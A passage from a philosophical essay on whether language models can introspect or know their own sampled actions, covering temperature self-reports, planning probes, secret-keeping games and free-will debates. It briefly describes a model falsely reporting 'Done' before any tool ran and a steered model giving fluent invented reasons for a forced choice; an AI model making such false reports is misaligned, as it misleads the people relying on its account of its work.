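Comșa and Shanahan then asked Gemini 1.0 Pro about its temperature. When they asked directly, it usually answered that it didn't have one, and sometimes answered as if the question were about body heat. Its answers improved when they told it to write a sentence about elephants first and use the sentence to judge whether its temperature was high or low. At a setting of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered "LOW". At 1.5, it wrote of hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "HIGH". The temperature affected the sentence, which in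 turn affected the report. Comșa and Shanahan offer these examples as illustrations and say that the model's answers were not always correct.

Kind (2025), in *Raising the Bar for LLM Introspection*, describes a thought experiment that breaks the link between a model's temperature and the text in its reply. The experimenter sets the temperature high but prefills the reply with the dull sentence about the largest land animals and the reasoning that follows it. The model will presumably still conclude "LOW", and be wrong, because it is assessing whatever text is in its reply, regardless of who wrote it. Kind proposes a stricter test, in which models with different internal states must give correspondingly different one-token answers to the same prompt. A model's report of its temperature could never pass this test, but its report of a trained-in habit might. Kind expected current models to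 fail such a test, but became more optimistic on learning that Binder and colleagues had already run something like it.

### "Crazy" sentences

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) turned the elephant example into an experiment. They asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash to write a sentence and then judge their temperature from it. The prompt asked for a "factual" sentence, a "crazy" one, or just a sentence, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game World of Warcraft). The temperature ran from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, with three runs at each step.

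All four models nearly always reported a high temperature after a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a "factual" sentence, regardless of the actual temperature. The subject of the sentence had less influence. Three of the four reported "HIGH" more often for the imaginary creatures than for elephants.

The models seem to have judged their temperature from the style of the sentence, as any reader could, rather than from the probabilities their own networks had computed. When a prompt asks for a crazy sentence, the network gives crazy words high probabilities. A model that judged its temperature by how surprising its words were, given the prompt, would not have mistaken this expected oddness for randomness.

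In a second experiment, Song and colleagues tested whether a model can judge the temperature of its own sentences better than other models can. They took the sentences written at temperatures of at most 0.5 or at least 1.5 and had each of the four models judge all of them, with a note of what the prompt had asked for. Models' reports on their own sentences were no more accurate than other models' judgements, and neither were better than chance.

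Chance-level accuracy weakens the original example more than any argument over definitions, because even the lightweight definition requires an accurate report. But it does not show that the task is impossible. For the three words in the weather example, each draw gives about 0.31 nats of evidence on average for a temperature of 0.5 over one of 2 when the true setting is 0.5. Ten such draws would typically favour the right answer by more than 20 to 1. However, most tokens in a chat reply are nearly certain at any ordinary temperature, so they give almost no evidence, and a short sentence may contain only a few uncertain ones. A model would need a longer text and would have to judge it using its own probabilities.

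### Whose temperature is it?

Song and colleagues also reject the lightweight definition itself. If an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes, he can correctly report that he has a fever. His fever caused the reading and the reading caused his report, so he satisfies the definition, but he has not introspected. They propose that introspection must give a system information about its internal states more reliably than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. A model that judges its temperature from its own sentence about elephants fails this test even when it is right, because anyone else can read the sentence too.

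Zakharova reaches a similar conclusion in *Missing the Subject*, using an older idea from philosophy. If I feel hungry, I may be wrong that it is hunger, but I cannot sensibly wonder whether the hungry person is me. Philosophers call this immunity to error through misidentification. It depends on the kind of information behind the judgement, since what I feel from the inside concerns only me. A model that infers a high temperature from a sentence lacks this immunity, so it still makes sense to ask, in Zakharova's words, "Someone has a high temperature setting, but is it me?"

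Zakharova's human example is a person who writes a paragraph about elephants, rereads it, finds it muddled and concludes that she must have been anxious at the time. Anxiety may well have caused the muddle, but the writer would have drawn the same conclusion about a stranger's paragraph, so she is interpreting a text rather than introspecting. Zakharova also argues that defining introspection as self-monitoring is far too broad, because the definition would include a network of thermostats that tracks its own states and reports them to a phone, and nobody thinks such a network introspects.

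### In defence of the lightweight view

Comșa and Shanahan can reply that people may not meet this standard. Some philosophers and psychologists hold that we learn about our own minds largely as we learn about other people's, by interpreting what we do and say. In experiments by Nisbett and Wilson in 1977, participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that were not the actual causes. If human introspection is at least partly self-interpretation, then a model's inference from its own output should not be ruled out as introspection just because it is inference. Singh and colleagues, who doubt that models introspect in a stronger sense, accept that this inferential kind is easier to achieve.

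The text doesn't have to be public either. A reasoning model could write a sample sentence and assess it in hidden reasoning, then give the user only the verdict, much as a person tries out a thought in her head to see how she feels about it. Song and colleagues answer that this privacy is superficial, because an outsider could prompt the same model for a sentence and assess that.

Kind's prefill example is also weaker evidence against introspection than it seems. Zakharova describes the philosopher Gareth Evans's view of a parallel case. If someone else's past somehow caused my apparent memory, I am not remembering, but this does not discredit ordinary memory. A defender of model introspection could likewise say that a model only seems to introspect when judging prefilled text, but does introspect when judging a sentence it generated. The parallel is imperfect because other people's experiences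 do not normally turn up among my memories, whereas developers routinely put text into models' replies. Some models can detect a prefill from their stored activations, but not reliably.

The best part of the defence is a method that Comșa and Shanahan mention only briefly. A model could measure its uncertainty by generating several answers to a question and checking how much they agree. The summaries in Kirchhof's experiment showed that a set of samples is a good measure, unlike the elephant sentence, which is a single sample whose style depends on the prompt. Whether to call this method introspection is partly a choice of words, but it does let a system learn something true about itself.

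### How a model can learn its odds

Sampling has a cost that one can calculate. If the true probability of a word is $p$ and a program draws $n$ independent samples, the typical error of the estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For "grey", at 66.5%, twenty samples give an error of about 10.6 percentage points. Reducing that to one point would take more than 2,200 samples. The samples must also come from separate runs. If the model lists its possible answers in a single reply, each item changes the odds of the next, which may partly explain why the reasoning models in Kirchhof's experiment did not improve on a bare answer. So a model needs a surrounding program to collect the samples and return them as text. If that program has access to the network's probabilities, it could return those instead.

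Simulation within the network takes much less compute than sampling because it needs only a single pass, and Binder's results suggest that training can improve it. But it has so far worked only for short answers, and it produces a prediction instead of a numerical probability. It also works from the unscaled probabilities, so even a perfect simulation would give the wrong odds at temperatures other than 1, whereas samples reflect everything the sampler does, including the temperature and any cut-off.

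## When sampling changes the wording and when it changes the act

The argument set out at the start concerns one particular token. A model cannot know before the draw that its next word will be "overcast", but people seldom know their acts in that much detail either. A dinner guest asked to pass the salt may know that she is agreeing without having chosen between "sure" and "of course". For Anscombe, an act is intentional under some descriptions and not under others. The teacher means to write, but she doesn't mean to make her chalk squeak. Likewise, a model might be settled on agreeing to a request while its exact words stay open, in which case the draw would determine only the wording.

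### From the odds of a word to the odds of an act

Suppose a user asks a model to delete some old log files, and the reply can open in four ways.

| First token | Probability | How the reply continues |
|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.50 | It complies |
| Okay | 0.30 | It complies |
| Done | 0.15 | It complies |
| I | 0.05 | It refuses ("I can't do that") |

The probability of an act $A$ is the average of its probability after each token, weighted by the odds of that token:

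$$P(A) = \sum_i p_i \, P(A \mid i).$$

Here the model complies with probability 0.95, although the most likely word has a probability of only 0.5. The entropy of the draw is 1.14 nats. Whether the model complies accounts for 0.20 nats, and which word it uses to comply accounts for the other 0.94, so more than four fifths of the entropy comes from wording.

These figures depend on how the act is described. "Sure" and "Okay" promise to delete the files, while "Done" reports that they are gone, which is false if no tool has run yet. In that case, the model is 95% likely to agree, but sampling still determines whether it also makes a false report, which has a probability of 15%. The example also assumes that the first word determines whether the model complies. If half the replies that began with "I" continued as "I'll do that now", the probability of complying would be 97.5%.

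In a long reply, small uncertainties about each token also tend to add up to uncertainty about the wording. If the most likely token at each of 100 positions has probability 0.98, the chance of sampling it every time is $0.98^{100}$, or about 13%. On average, two tokens will differ. If one such difference in a hundred changes what the reply does, and differences don't affect the later probabilities, the chance of a changed act is about 2%. But if the reply is an encryption key 100 tokens long, any difference makes the key wrong, so the model has only a 13% chance of giving the right one.

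### Evidence that acts can be settled early

*Intention Collapse* (Vera, 2026) distinguishes "micro-collapse", the sampling of a single token, from "macro-collapse", in which a plan formed before the first token constrains all later sampling. Several experiments have looked for such plans.

G. and Lindsey tested whether a model settles on a topic when the request leaves the topic open, using the eight open requests from their prefill experiments. They sampled 50 replies to each request at temperature 1, from a chat model and from its base version, and recorded the topics. For all eight requests, the most common topic made up a larger share of the chat model's replies than of the base model's, and the chat model's replies covered fewer topics.

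This result measures how likely a topic is, and a high probability doesn't show that the model has already chosen it. All 50 runs start from the same text, so the network is in the same state in each of them before the first draw. If 45 replies were about pizza and five about sushi, the draws must have made the difference. So before the first token, a topic is fixed only to the extent that practically every run would arrive at it. The earlier experiment with swapped activations is better evidence for a stored topic.

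Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, found that a model's activations at the prompt already encode the length of its reply, the character a story will be about, and the option it will choose at the end of a multiple-choice answer. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, found signs of planning in rhyming verse in models with as few as 1 billion parameters. Changing the activations at the end of one line altered both the next line's rhyme and the words leading up to it.

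The closest test of an act is by Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*. They gave two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, requests together with a list of tools. They then trained a simple classifier to predict, from the model's activations before it had written any reasoning, whether it would call a tool. The classifier's score was how often it ranked a case that ended in a tool call above one that did not, so guessing would score 0.5. It scored above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and request set, and above 0.95 in three of them. The early prediction agreed with one made at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time, and the late prediction matched the model's actual choice almost perfectly.

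A classifier could do well at this without detecting a decision. If a user asks for a song and the only tool sets the volume, anyone who reads the prompt can guess that a sensible model won't call it. The activations may therefore have shown how well the tools fitted the request. To test whether the activations affected the choice, Esakkiraja and colleagues pushed them towards or away from a tool call. With reasoning switched on, the strongest push reversed between 11% and 79% of choices, depending on the model, the requests and whether the push was towards or away from a call, while a push in an unrelated direction reversed none.

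When a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", it normally replied that it could not. When researchers steered it along this direction, its reasoning led it to set the volume to 100. Such reversals show that the direction influences the choice, but they are weaker evidence that the model had already chosen before it began reasoning, because the steering continued while it wrote its reasoning. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* reports similar results for answers to questions. A classifier predicted the final answer before the written reasoning with a score above 0.9 on most tasks, and steering changed more than half of the answers.

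### Games that need a secret

In some tasks a model appears to have made a choice when it has made none. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) illustrate this in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* with twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. A person who plays fairly picks an object and sticks to it, but they argue that a chat model only produces answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the user gives up and asks what the object was, the model names something that fits. If the user regenerates that reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well, which could not happen if it had chosen one at the start.

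*Demystifying the oracle* (2026) turns this into a classroom demonstration and compares it with the physicist John Wheeler's "surprise" version of Twenty Questions, which starts with no object and gradually produces one through the questions and answers.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, made the point measurable. They told 17 models from 2024 and 2025 to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without revealing it, followed this with a fixed reply saying that the model had done so, and asked "Is the number you're thinking of 7?" or the same about another number. They ran each question 200 times. If a model has one number in mind and answers honestly, then

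$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} P(\text{yes} \mid \text{"Is it } i\text{?"}) = 1,$$

because it says yes to exactly one of the ten. For nine of the models the sum was zero or within 0.01 of it. They denied every number. DeepSeek-R1 reached 0.64, and a version of GPT-4o from August 2024 came close to passing, at 1.085.

Even that version of GPT-4o had probably not picked a number. It said yes to 7 in 60.5% of trials, to 6 in 20% and to 8 in 12.5%. The text before the question was the same in every trial, so the network reached the question in the same state, apart from rounding, and could not have been holding 7 in one trial and 6 in another. If it held a number and answered honestly, it would have said yes to that number in every trial and never to any other. The sum was also 2.18 for the range 1 to 3 and 0.08 for the range 1 to 20, so the result near 1 looks like a coincidence.

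A longer game from the same study is weaker evidence. GPT-4o had to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with other things in weight, length and so on. It avoided contradicting itself in only 13.5% of games. When the researchers told it at every step which object it was supposed to have in mind, the figure rose only to 21%, so many of the contradictions must have come from poor comparisons.

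*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these tests, adds a proof. Suppose the board shows "_ a _ e" and the player guesses the letter c. If the secret word is "cake", the host must fill in the c, and if it is "lake", the host must say there isn't one. The public conversation is the same in both cases, so a model that works only from that conversation has the same odds of giving each reply and cannot be reliably right in both.

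The proof rules out only keeping a secret that could have been either word. A model that played "cake" in every game could work out its secret again from the public text at each turn and never contradict itself. An ordinary network can therefore have a fixed secret without writing it down, but to have a different secret each time, it needs something that varies between games, such as a random draw, and a record of the result.

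Baldelli and colleagues tested this with four open reasoning models, two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family and two from Alibaba's Qwen3. Chat services commonly delete a model's private reasoning after each turn, so a word chosen there is lost. After four turns of Hangman, the researchers copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch they asked the model for its secret word, and in each of the others they asked whether the word was a particular candidate that fitted the board. A model passed if it answered yes to the word it had revealed and no to the rest. With the reasoning deleted, the models passed in 2% to 12% of games. With the reasoning kept, they passed in 82% to 98%. With a short private note that a program made the model update each turn, they passed in 76% to 100%. Shanahan and colleagues had suggested this remedy in a footnote in 2023.

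Networks can represent a topic without stating it, so the difficulty lies in making a choice and keeping it. *Internal State Control Is a General Property of LLMs* reports that when a model is prompted to think about a given concept, its activations represent that concept more strongly than usual, even in a model with 270 million parameters. But the prompt names the concept, and the network can read it again at every step.

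### Where an open act gets settled

In an ordinary model, the draws are the only source of chance apart from rounding. If an act is still open when the reply begins, the draws have to settle it somewhere along the way. Write $P_t$ for the probability of the act after $t$ tokens, and suppose that the finished reply, $T$ tokens long, leaves no doubt about whether the act occurred. Then the expected squared movements of this probability add up to a fixed amount:

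$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\left[(P_t - P_{t-1})^2\right] = P_0\,(1 - P_0).$$

The total is 0.0475 for the model that is 95% likely to comply and 0.24 for one that is 60% likely. Either a hundred movements of about five percentage points each or one large jump could make up that 0.24, and the equation doesn't determine which happens.

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for "forking tokens" in GPT-3.5's responses, points where picking a different token leads to a very different spread of outcomes. They went through one response to a question token by token. At each position, they substituted every alternative that had a probability of at least 5%, let the model finish the response 30 times from each, and recorded the final answers.

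In one question, the model had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. Until the reasoning named an actress, the most common final answer was Robin Tunney, which was correct. The next token was "Mia", for Mia Sara, who was born in a different year, and from then on nearly every continuation ended with Mia Sara. If the token had been "Robin", the outcomes would have been completely different. Some forks were less obvious. In a problem about electricity use, the answer depended on whether the model opened a bracket or wrote "by".

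Bigelow and colleagues found at least one sharp change in 63% of problems that involved joining the last letters of names, 43% of general-knowledge questions, 7% of short stories with two possible endings, and none of the problems about tracking a coin.

With 30 continuations, chance can move an estimate near 50% by about nine percentage points, so some of the movement in that study could have been noise. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, August 2026) repeated the analysis on 100 multiple-choice questions, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a reasoning model of the same size. It used 200 continuations per alternative, and 1,000 for two of the questions. With that much data, most of the apparent movement disappeared. The odds of each final answer stayed flat or drifted slowly for long stretches, then changed suddenly at a few points, sometimes within a single token.

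Most draws in these answers changed only the wording, but a few changed the outcome. The answers came from small models responding to short questions, and nobody has shown that the pattern holds when a large model works for hours with tools. The network's state seems to reflect how uncertain the outcome still is. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found that a reasoning model was easier to steer by changing its activations at the tokens where it was more uncertain.

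Bigelow and colleagues (2024) compare forking with a slip of the tongue. Someone who means to say "Billy woke up in a hotel" but says "hole" will usually correct the word and keep the story the same, like Anscombe's shopper. A language model might instead go on to tell a story about a hole, changing the story to fit the word, like the detective. The difference is greatest at a fork, because the network had no settled plan that the word could contradict. When it does have a plan, the prefill experiments show that it can sometimes detect that a word doesn't fit.

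### Decisions in written reasoning

Suppose a user asks a reasoning model to free some disk space. At one point in its reasoning, the next sentence will be "I will delete the file" with probability 0.6 or "I will archive the file" with probability 0.4. The model deletes the file 99% of the time after writing the first sentence and 2% of the time after writing the second. Before the model writes either sentence, the chance of deletion is about 60%. By the time it writes the tool call that deletes the file, sampling has little effect on whether it deletes the file.

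The argument's first premise, that a draw fixes what the system emits, therefore matters little for the tool call. The call was almost certain before the model began to write it, and the network had the information needed to predict it. But the argument applies fully to the sentence in the reasoning, where a draw picked "delete" over "archive".

A sentence such as "I will delete the file" doesn't always decide the action. In the tool-calling experiments, the choice was usually predictable before the reasoning began. If the chance of deletion was already 98%, the sentence mostly puts into words what the network was going to do anyway. But the early and late readings disagreed in up to a fifth of cases, and in those cases something in the reasoning may have changed the outcome. Vera found that reasoning narrowed the options in a small experiment with Mistral-7B on school mathematics. The entropy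 just before the model's answer was 0.26 nats when it wrote out its reasoning, compared with 0.98 when it answered at once. This entropy was of little use for predicting which individual answers would be right.

When the sentence does settle the matter, the model might know that it will delete the file because it has decided to, or because it has read that it will. The argument for reading is that the word "delete" reached the network as input, like any other word, and what the network can predict about the tool call depends on that input. Someone else reading the reasoning could make the same prediction.

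People can make up their minds by saying or writing something. Someone who can't choose between two restaurants may settle the matter by saying "Let's go to the Thai place." The sentence is her decision, and it guides what she does next. She doesn't listen to herself and infer that she will probably eat Thai food. "I will delete the file" plays a similar role in the model's reasoning because it causes the deletion. By contrast, a student who estimates from his past marks that he will fail does not fail because of the estimate.

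Asking the model for its reasons would not settle which account is right. If it answers that the disk was full, it has given the kind of reason Anscombe looked for, rather than evidence such as its notes. But models also give fluent reasons for choices researchers forced on them, as Qwen3-4B did for setting the volume to 100.

The comparison with the restaurant is closest after the sentence, when the plan guides the model's output and knowing the plan is a good way of knowing what the model will do. It is weaker for the sentence itself. The woman might have said "Thai" by accident when she meant "Italian", and she would then correct herself. At an even fork, the model has nothing to correct, since its state before the draw supported both plans. Whether the draw can still count as the model's own choice is a separate question. But an ordinary network cannot tell a drawn word from an inserted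 one, so if a researcher replaced "delete" with "archive" at that point and changed the rest of the sentence to match, the model would almost certainly archive the file.

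## Whether a random draw can be the model's own choice

In *The Token Not Taken* (2026), Hydari and Iqbal work through the case of a language model that handles refund requests for an online shop. The model has four possible next tokens, each of which starts a different action: looking up the order (63.7% probability), passing the case to a person (20.2%), asking the customer a question (14.2%), or denying the request (1.9%). If a thousand customers sent the same message, the sampler would pick a denial for about 19 of them.

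Most people would say the model turned those customers down. But in the argument set out at the start, the network is the agent and sampling is something that happens to it. On that view, the network assigned a low probability to a denial, and a separate program issued one anyway.

### Keshet's argument with and without the sampler

Keshet's conclusion is about moral responsibility. We can blame a person for deliberate deception because it expresses a commitment of hers, but we don't normally blame her for harm she causes during an epileptic seizure. Such commitments require states that mean something to the agent and actions the agent can take as its own, and Keshet thinks language models lack both. A thermometer that wrongly shows 22°C has malfunctioned, but it has not made a mistake, because the reading is about temperature only for the people who use it. Keshet identifies free will with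 the kind of agency that commitments require.

Keshet argues that randomness does not make a model the author of its output, even though sampled answers to the same prompt vary and so may look like choices. This seems right, since a roulette wheel also produces varied results without choosing them.

But this shows only that sampling doesn't create authorship, not that it would remove authorship from a system that already had it. On Keshet's account, free will depends on acting for reasons and owning one's actions, whether or not they are predetermined, so a random step should not count for or against it. Keshet lists greedy decoding, which involves no random draw, as a sampling strategy. If the shop switched to greedy decoding, its model would always look up the order first, but by Keshet's standards it would be no more the author of that action than before.

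The rest of the case depends on claims about meaning. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that manipulating symbols by rules is not enough for understanding them. In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how symbols could mean anything to a system that only relates them to other symbols. Keshet applies both arguments to language models. If they succeed, they apply equally to a model that uses greedy decoding and to one that receives its random number in advance.

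In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) argue that a language model is not an autonomous agent, partly because it doesn't generate its own goals and its own activity neither produces it nor directly affects it. An animal, by contrast, has to keep itself alive by what it does. This argument doesn't rely on sampling.

### Functionalist and compatibilist replies

Functionalists hold that a state is a belief or an intention because of its causes and effects, whatever the system is made of. Keshet answers that matching a person's inputs and outputs doesn't make a system's states meaningful to the system. This is a better objection to behaviourism than to functionalism, because functionalists also care about how the system is organised between input and output.

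*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) examines that internal organisation. One of its examples is Othello-GPT, which researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello without describing the board or the rules. Simple classifiers could identify from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude from this and similar findings that language models represent the world by the standards of the leading theories that explain representation in physical terms. They find the evidence inconclusive as to whether models also have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. Keshet could accept that the network represents the board and still deny that the board means anything to it.

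Compatibilists hold that people can act freely even if everything they do is determined. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, defends a version in which a free agent acts on beliefs and goals, has more than one course of action open to it, and controls what it does through those beliefs and goals. List argues that a low-level description of a system doesn't rule out a true description of it as an agent. For example, a person's brain consists of firing neurons, and we still explain her vote by what she wants. So even if statistical correlations govern a model's behaviour, as Keshet says, reasons may still play a part.

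List doesn't claim that any current system meets the conditions. The philosopher Frank Martela claims that two agents built on language models do meet them, according to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*.

Keshet and List agree that randomness doesn't make an action free, so their dispute is not really about sampling. But we can use List's condition of control to test what sampling takes away. On this account, a mental state controls an action if the agent would not have acted that way without the state, and would still have acted that way with it in similar circumstances. If I raise my arm to vote "yes" in a committee, my intention meets both requirements.

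When the action is denying the refund, the network's state before the draw fails the second test, because the system does something else about 98 times in 100 from exactly the same state. Even looking up the order, the most likely action, follows from that state only 64 times in 100. The state may still fully control whether the system deals with the refund at all, since every likely token leads to an action that does.

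### Network and sampler as one agent

The alternative is to treat the network and the sampler together as the agent. Hydari and Iqbal place both inside a loop that also contains instructions, memory and tools. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that questions about representation mainly concern the language model, while questions about action mainly concern the chatbot, which developers build by sampling from the model. According to List, free will belongs to the AI system as a whole, just as it belongs to a person rather than to her brain.

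There is a good case for counting a random draw as the model's own choice. Without some way of selecting tokens, a network produces only probabilities, not an answer. The sampler does mindless arithmetic, but so does each part of the network, and the neurons in a brain are presumably mindless too, so mindlessness alone doesn't rule out treating the sampler as part of the model.

If the sampler uses a pseudorandom generator, the larger agent even contains everything that determines its next output. Hydari and Iqbal write this as

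$$Y = D(P(\cdot \mid S),\, R),$$

where $S$ is the agent's current state, $P$ gives the network's probabilities, $D$ is the sampler's procedure and $R$ is the state of the random number generator. If $R$ is part of the agent, nothing outside the agent has to settle which token comes next. But containing this information is different from knowing it. A person's body may contain everything that will determine when she next sneezes, and she still can't say when that will be.

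The two parts of the larger agent also have different pieces of what it would need to know. The sampler gets the chosen token's ID first, but only adds it to the text. The network relates "deny" to refunds and customers, but it doesn't receive the token until the next pass.

The sampler's choice reaches the network as input text, just as a customer's message or a researcher's prefill does. A defender could say that this delay is tiny and that the information passes between two parts of one agent, so the agent isn't observing anything. But people can learn about themselves by observation. A woman whose stomach rumbles at dinner made the noise herself, but she found out about it by hearing it, like everyone else at the table.

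If the sampler is part of the agent, premise 1 no longer shows that something outside the agent fixes the token. Premises 3 and 4 are unaffected, because the part that represents and reports what the system is doing still receives the result only after the draw. The draw now happens inside the agent, but that alone does not make it the agent's action, just as digestion happens inside a person without being one of her actions. Including the sampler also does not give the agent control in List's sense, because the generator's state makes a difference to the output but is neither a belief nor a goal.

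### Tossing a coin

People also let chance settle what they do. Stone (2014), in *Non-Reasoned Decision-Making*, distinguishes four ways of deciding when the reasons a person knows of don't single out one option: picking, randomizing (such as by tossing a coin), deferring and judging.

On the standard theory of rational choice, a coin toss can never be better than simply taking the best option. If one option is worth $a$, the other is worth $b$, and the coin selects the first with probability $p$, the toss is worth

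$$p\,a + (1-p)\,b,$$

which cannot exceed the larger of $a$ and $b$. As *Why Be Random?* explains, this theory permits randomizing only when the options look equally attractive.

An agent has a reason to randomize when an opponent can exploit predictable behaviour. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* describes a security agent that inspects one of four servers at a time, while an attacker learns its habits and attacks the server it inspects least. If $p_i$ is the probability of inspecting server $i$, the attack succeeds with probability $1 - \min_i p_i$. The agent does best by inspecting each server a quarter of the time, which limits the attacker's success rate to 75%. The researchers told three Gemini models to do this and called each one 1,024 times. The attacker would have succeeded 96.6% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5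 Flash.

A security guard with this problem could roll a die to decide where to go. The same paper found that the strongest language models could do something similar, at least in simple cases, by converting a random number in the prompt into a choice with the required odds. They failed when they had to produce the randomness themselves.

Someone who tosses a coin to decide between two trains has to look to see how it landed. Once she accepts the result, she knows which train she is taking without having to observe herself. She sees the result before she acts, so she can also reject it, perhaps because her disappointment shows her that she wanted the later train. A model that receives a random number in its prompt is in a similar position. In ordinary sampling, however, the draw happens after the network has computed the probabilities, and it directly determines the next token.

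### Picking for no reason

Picking is a more awkward comparison for the argument, because someone who picks uses no coin and has nothing to look at. In *Opting*, Ullmann-Margalit (1985) gives the example of taking one candy from a bowl of identical ones. You want a candy, but you have no reason to take any particular one. Leibniz held that there can be no choice in such a case, because a choice must have a reason. In a 1977 paper, Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser called it picking rather than choosing. Sunstein's *Picking vs. Choosing* quotes their definition of choosing, which requires a person's act to be "determined by the differences in one's preferences" over the alternatives. A pick can be important, since the reasons for two important options can also be equally balanced.

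Suppose a football captain calls "heads" at the coin toss before a match. She has no reason to prefer it to "tails", and for all we know, a random event in her brain decided the call. Yet she knows what she is calling without having to hear herself say it. So the lack of a reason for one word over another can't be what prevents a model from knowing its next word. If a random event did decide her call, randomness somewhere in the process can't be enough to prevent it either.

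By contrast, someone who reaches into the bowl with her eyes shut knows that she is taking a candy, but she has to look at what is in her hand to know which one. She takes a candy intentionally, but she doesn't intentionally take that one.

In the captain's case, chance affects what she intends to say, and that intention then guides her speech. In the bowl case, the person intends only to take some candy, and chance determines the rest. Ordinary sampling is more like the bowl case. The network's state may favour a word for dull weather, but the sampler picks "overcast" only after the network has computed the probabilities. A network that receives its random number in advance is closer to the captain's case.

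How much the choice depends on the sampler also varies between models. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* measured the probability that networks gave to each digit from 0 to 9 when asked to pick one at random without reasoning first. The base version of OLMo3-7B gave each digit between about 6% and 14%, so the result depended almost entirely on the draw. The version trained to reason gave 69% to the digit 3, so the result was largely settled before the draw.

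The researchers note that when such a model reasons before answering, its reasoning may already commit it to a digit. The draw that determines the answer then happens during the reasoning, and the network receives the result before it answers.

### The luck objection

Philosophers were arguing about chance in human choices long before language models existed. Suppose a woman on her way to a job interview sees a stranger collapse in the street. She has strong reasons both to stop and to hurry on, and nothing determines which she will do. She stops. If we rewound the world to the moment before and let it run again, she might hurry on, although her character, reasons and thoughts were exactly the same. Nothing about her explains the difference, so it seems to be luck that she helped.

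This is only a thought experiment for a person, but a user can come close to running it on a language model by regenerating the reply. In the earlier example of the full disk, a hundred reruns from the same state would give about sixty plans to delete the file and forty to archive it.

The philosopher Robert Kane has to answer the objection because he believes free will is incompatible with determinism. In *Libertarianism* (2009), he holds that free agents must be the ultimate source of at least some of their own ends, and that they become so through what he calls self-forming actions. The woman in the street is trying to make herself stop and also to make herself go on. Chance affects which effort succeeds, but either way she does something she was trying to do, for reasons she already had. Information Philosopher's *Robert Kane's Libertarianism* distinguishes such choices from arbitrary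 ones because the agent has good reasons on both sides and can take responsibility for either result.

A similar reply may work for a reasoning model. Suppose the model has written that the disk is full and that someone may need the file later. The text then already contains a reason for whichever option the sampler picks, "delete" or "archive". But this covers only draws between options that are each supported by a reason. If the order was faulty and the customer has a receipt, a denial with a probability of 1.9% may have no reason in its favour.

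Even when there are good reasons on both sides, a 60% probability of writing "delete" is not obviously an effort to delete anything. The reasons must also belong to the agent. If the woman's motives are hers only because of earlier undetermined choices, the question of luck applies to those choices too. A model's inclinations come from training, including training on replies that the sampler helped to produce. This faintly resembles forming oneself, except that people or other AI systems rate the replies, as Goldstein and Levinstein note, and those ratings determine which replies training reinforces.

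*Self-Forming Actions, Snap Decisions, and Indeterminism* raises another difficulty for Kane, which fits language models particularly well. Undetermined choices may often happen without the person noticing, and this would undermine their control more than the indeterminism would. The woman in the street can at least feel torn and stop to think. A network cannot notice a draw as it happens, because its computation for that token is already over. It may still recognise beforehand that the decision is open, as when a reasoning model writes that it could delete or archive a file and asks the user which to do.

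### Refusing the result

In ordinary generation, nothing in the network can approve or reject a drawn token before it enters the text. A developer can rule out some results in advance. In the refund example, a top-p of 0.95 would remove the denial, because the other three options together have a probability of 98.1%. But this rule depends only on probabilities, so it would also remove the right action if the network had wrongly given it 1.9%.

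An action such as denying a refund usually takes effect after the model samples the token that selects it. In Hydari and Iqbal's loop, the application first interprets the model's output and may check it against rules, retry or send the case to a person. The shop could require a human to approve every denial. This would stop unwanted denials, but the approval step would be the model's own veto only if the agent included the shop's software and staff.

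A reasoning model can sometimes do the checking itself. If the draw produces "I should deny this" in the reasoning, the network processes those words together with the customer's receipt before it writes a tool call. If it then corrects itself 95% of the time, the chance of a denial falls from 1.9% to about 0.1%. The correction is also a series of sampled tokens, but the network's state strongly favours it, so chance has much less influence on the final act. Here the draw works more like a coin toss, because the network can still reject its suggestion before the system acts.

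When a model is equally likely to delete or archive, the network's state may not favour correcting either result. This need not be a failure of control, since a person who tosses a coin to choose between two trains may also be content with either. But the person has knowingly decided to leave the choice to chance, whereas a model's output is normally sampled whether or not its reasoning includes such a decision.

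## Whether knowing the odds can be knowing what one is doing

According to premise 5, acting intentionally requires knowing, without observation, what one is doing. If this requirement is too strong for people, a model might intentionally produce a token it could not foresee. Philosophers have tested the requirement mainly on people who succeed at something they doubted they could do. Such a person knows at best that she has a fair chance, and a network that has only probabilities for its next token seems to be in a similar position.

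### The carbon copier and Mary

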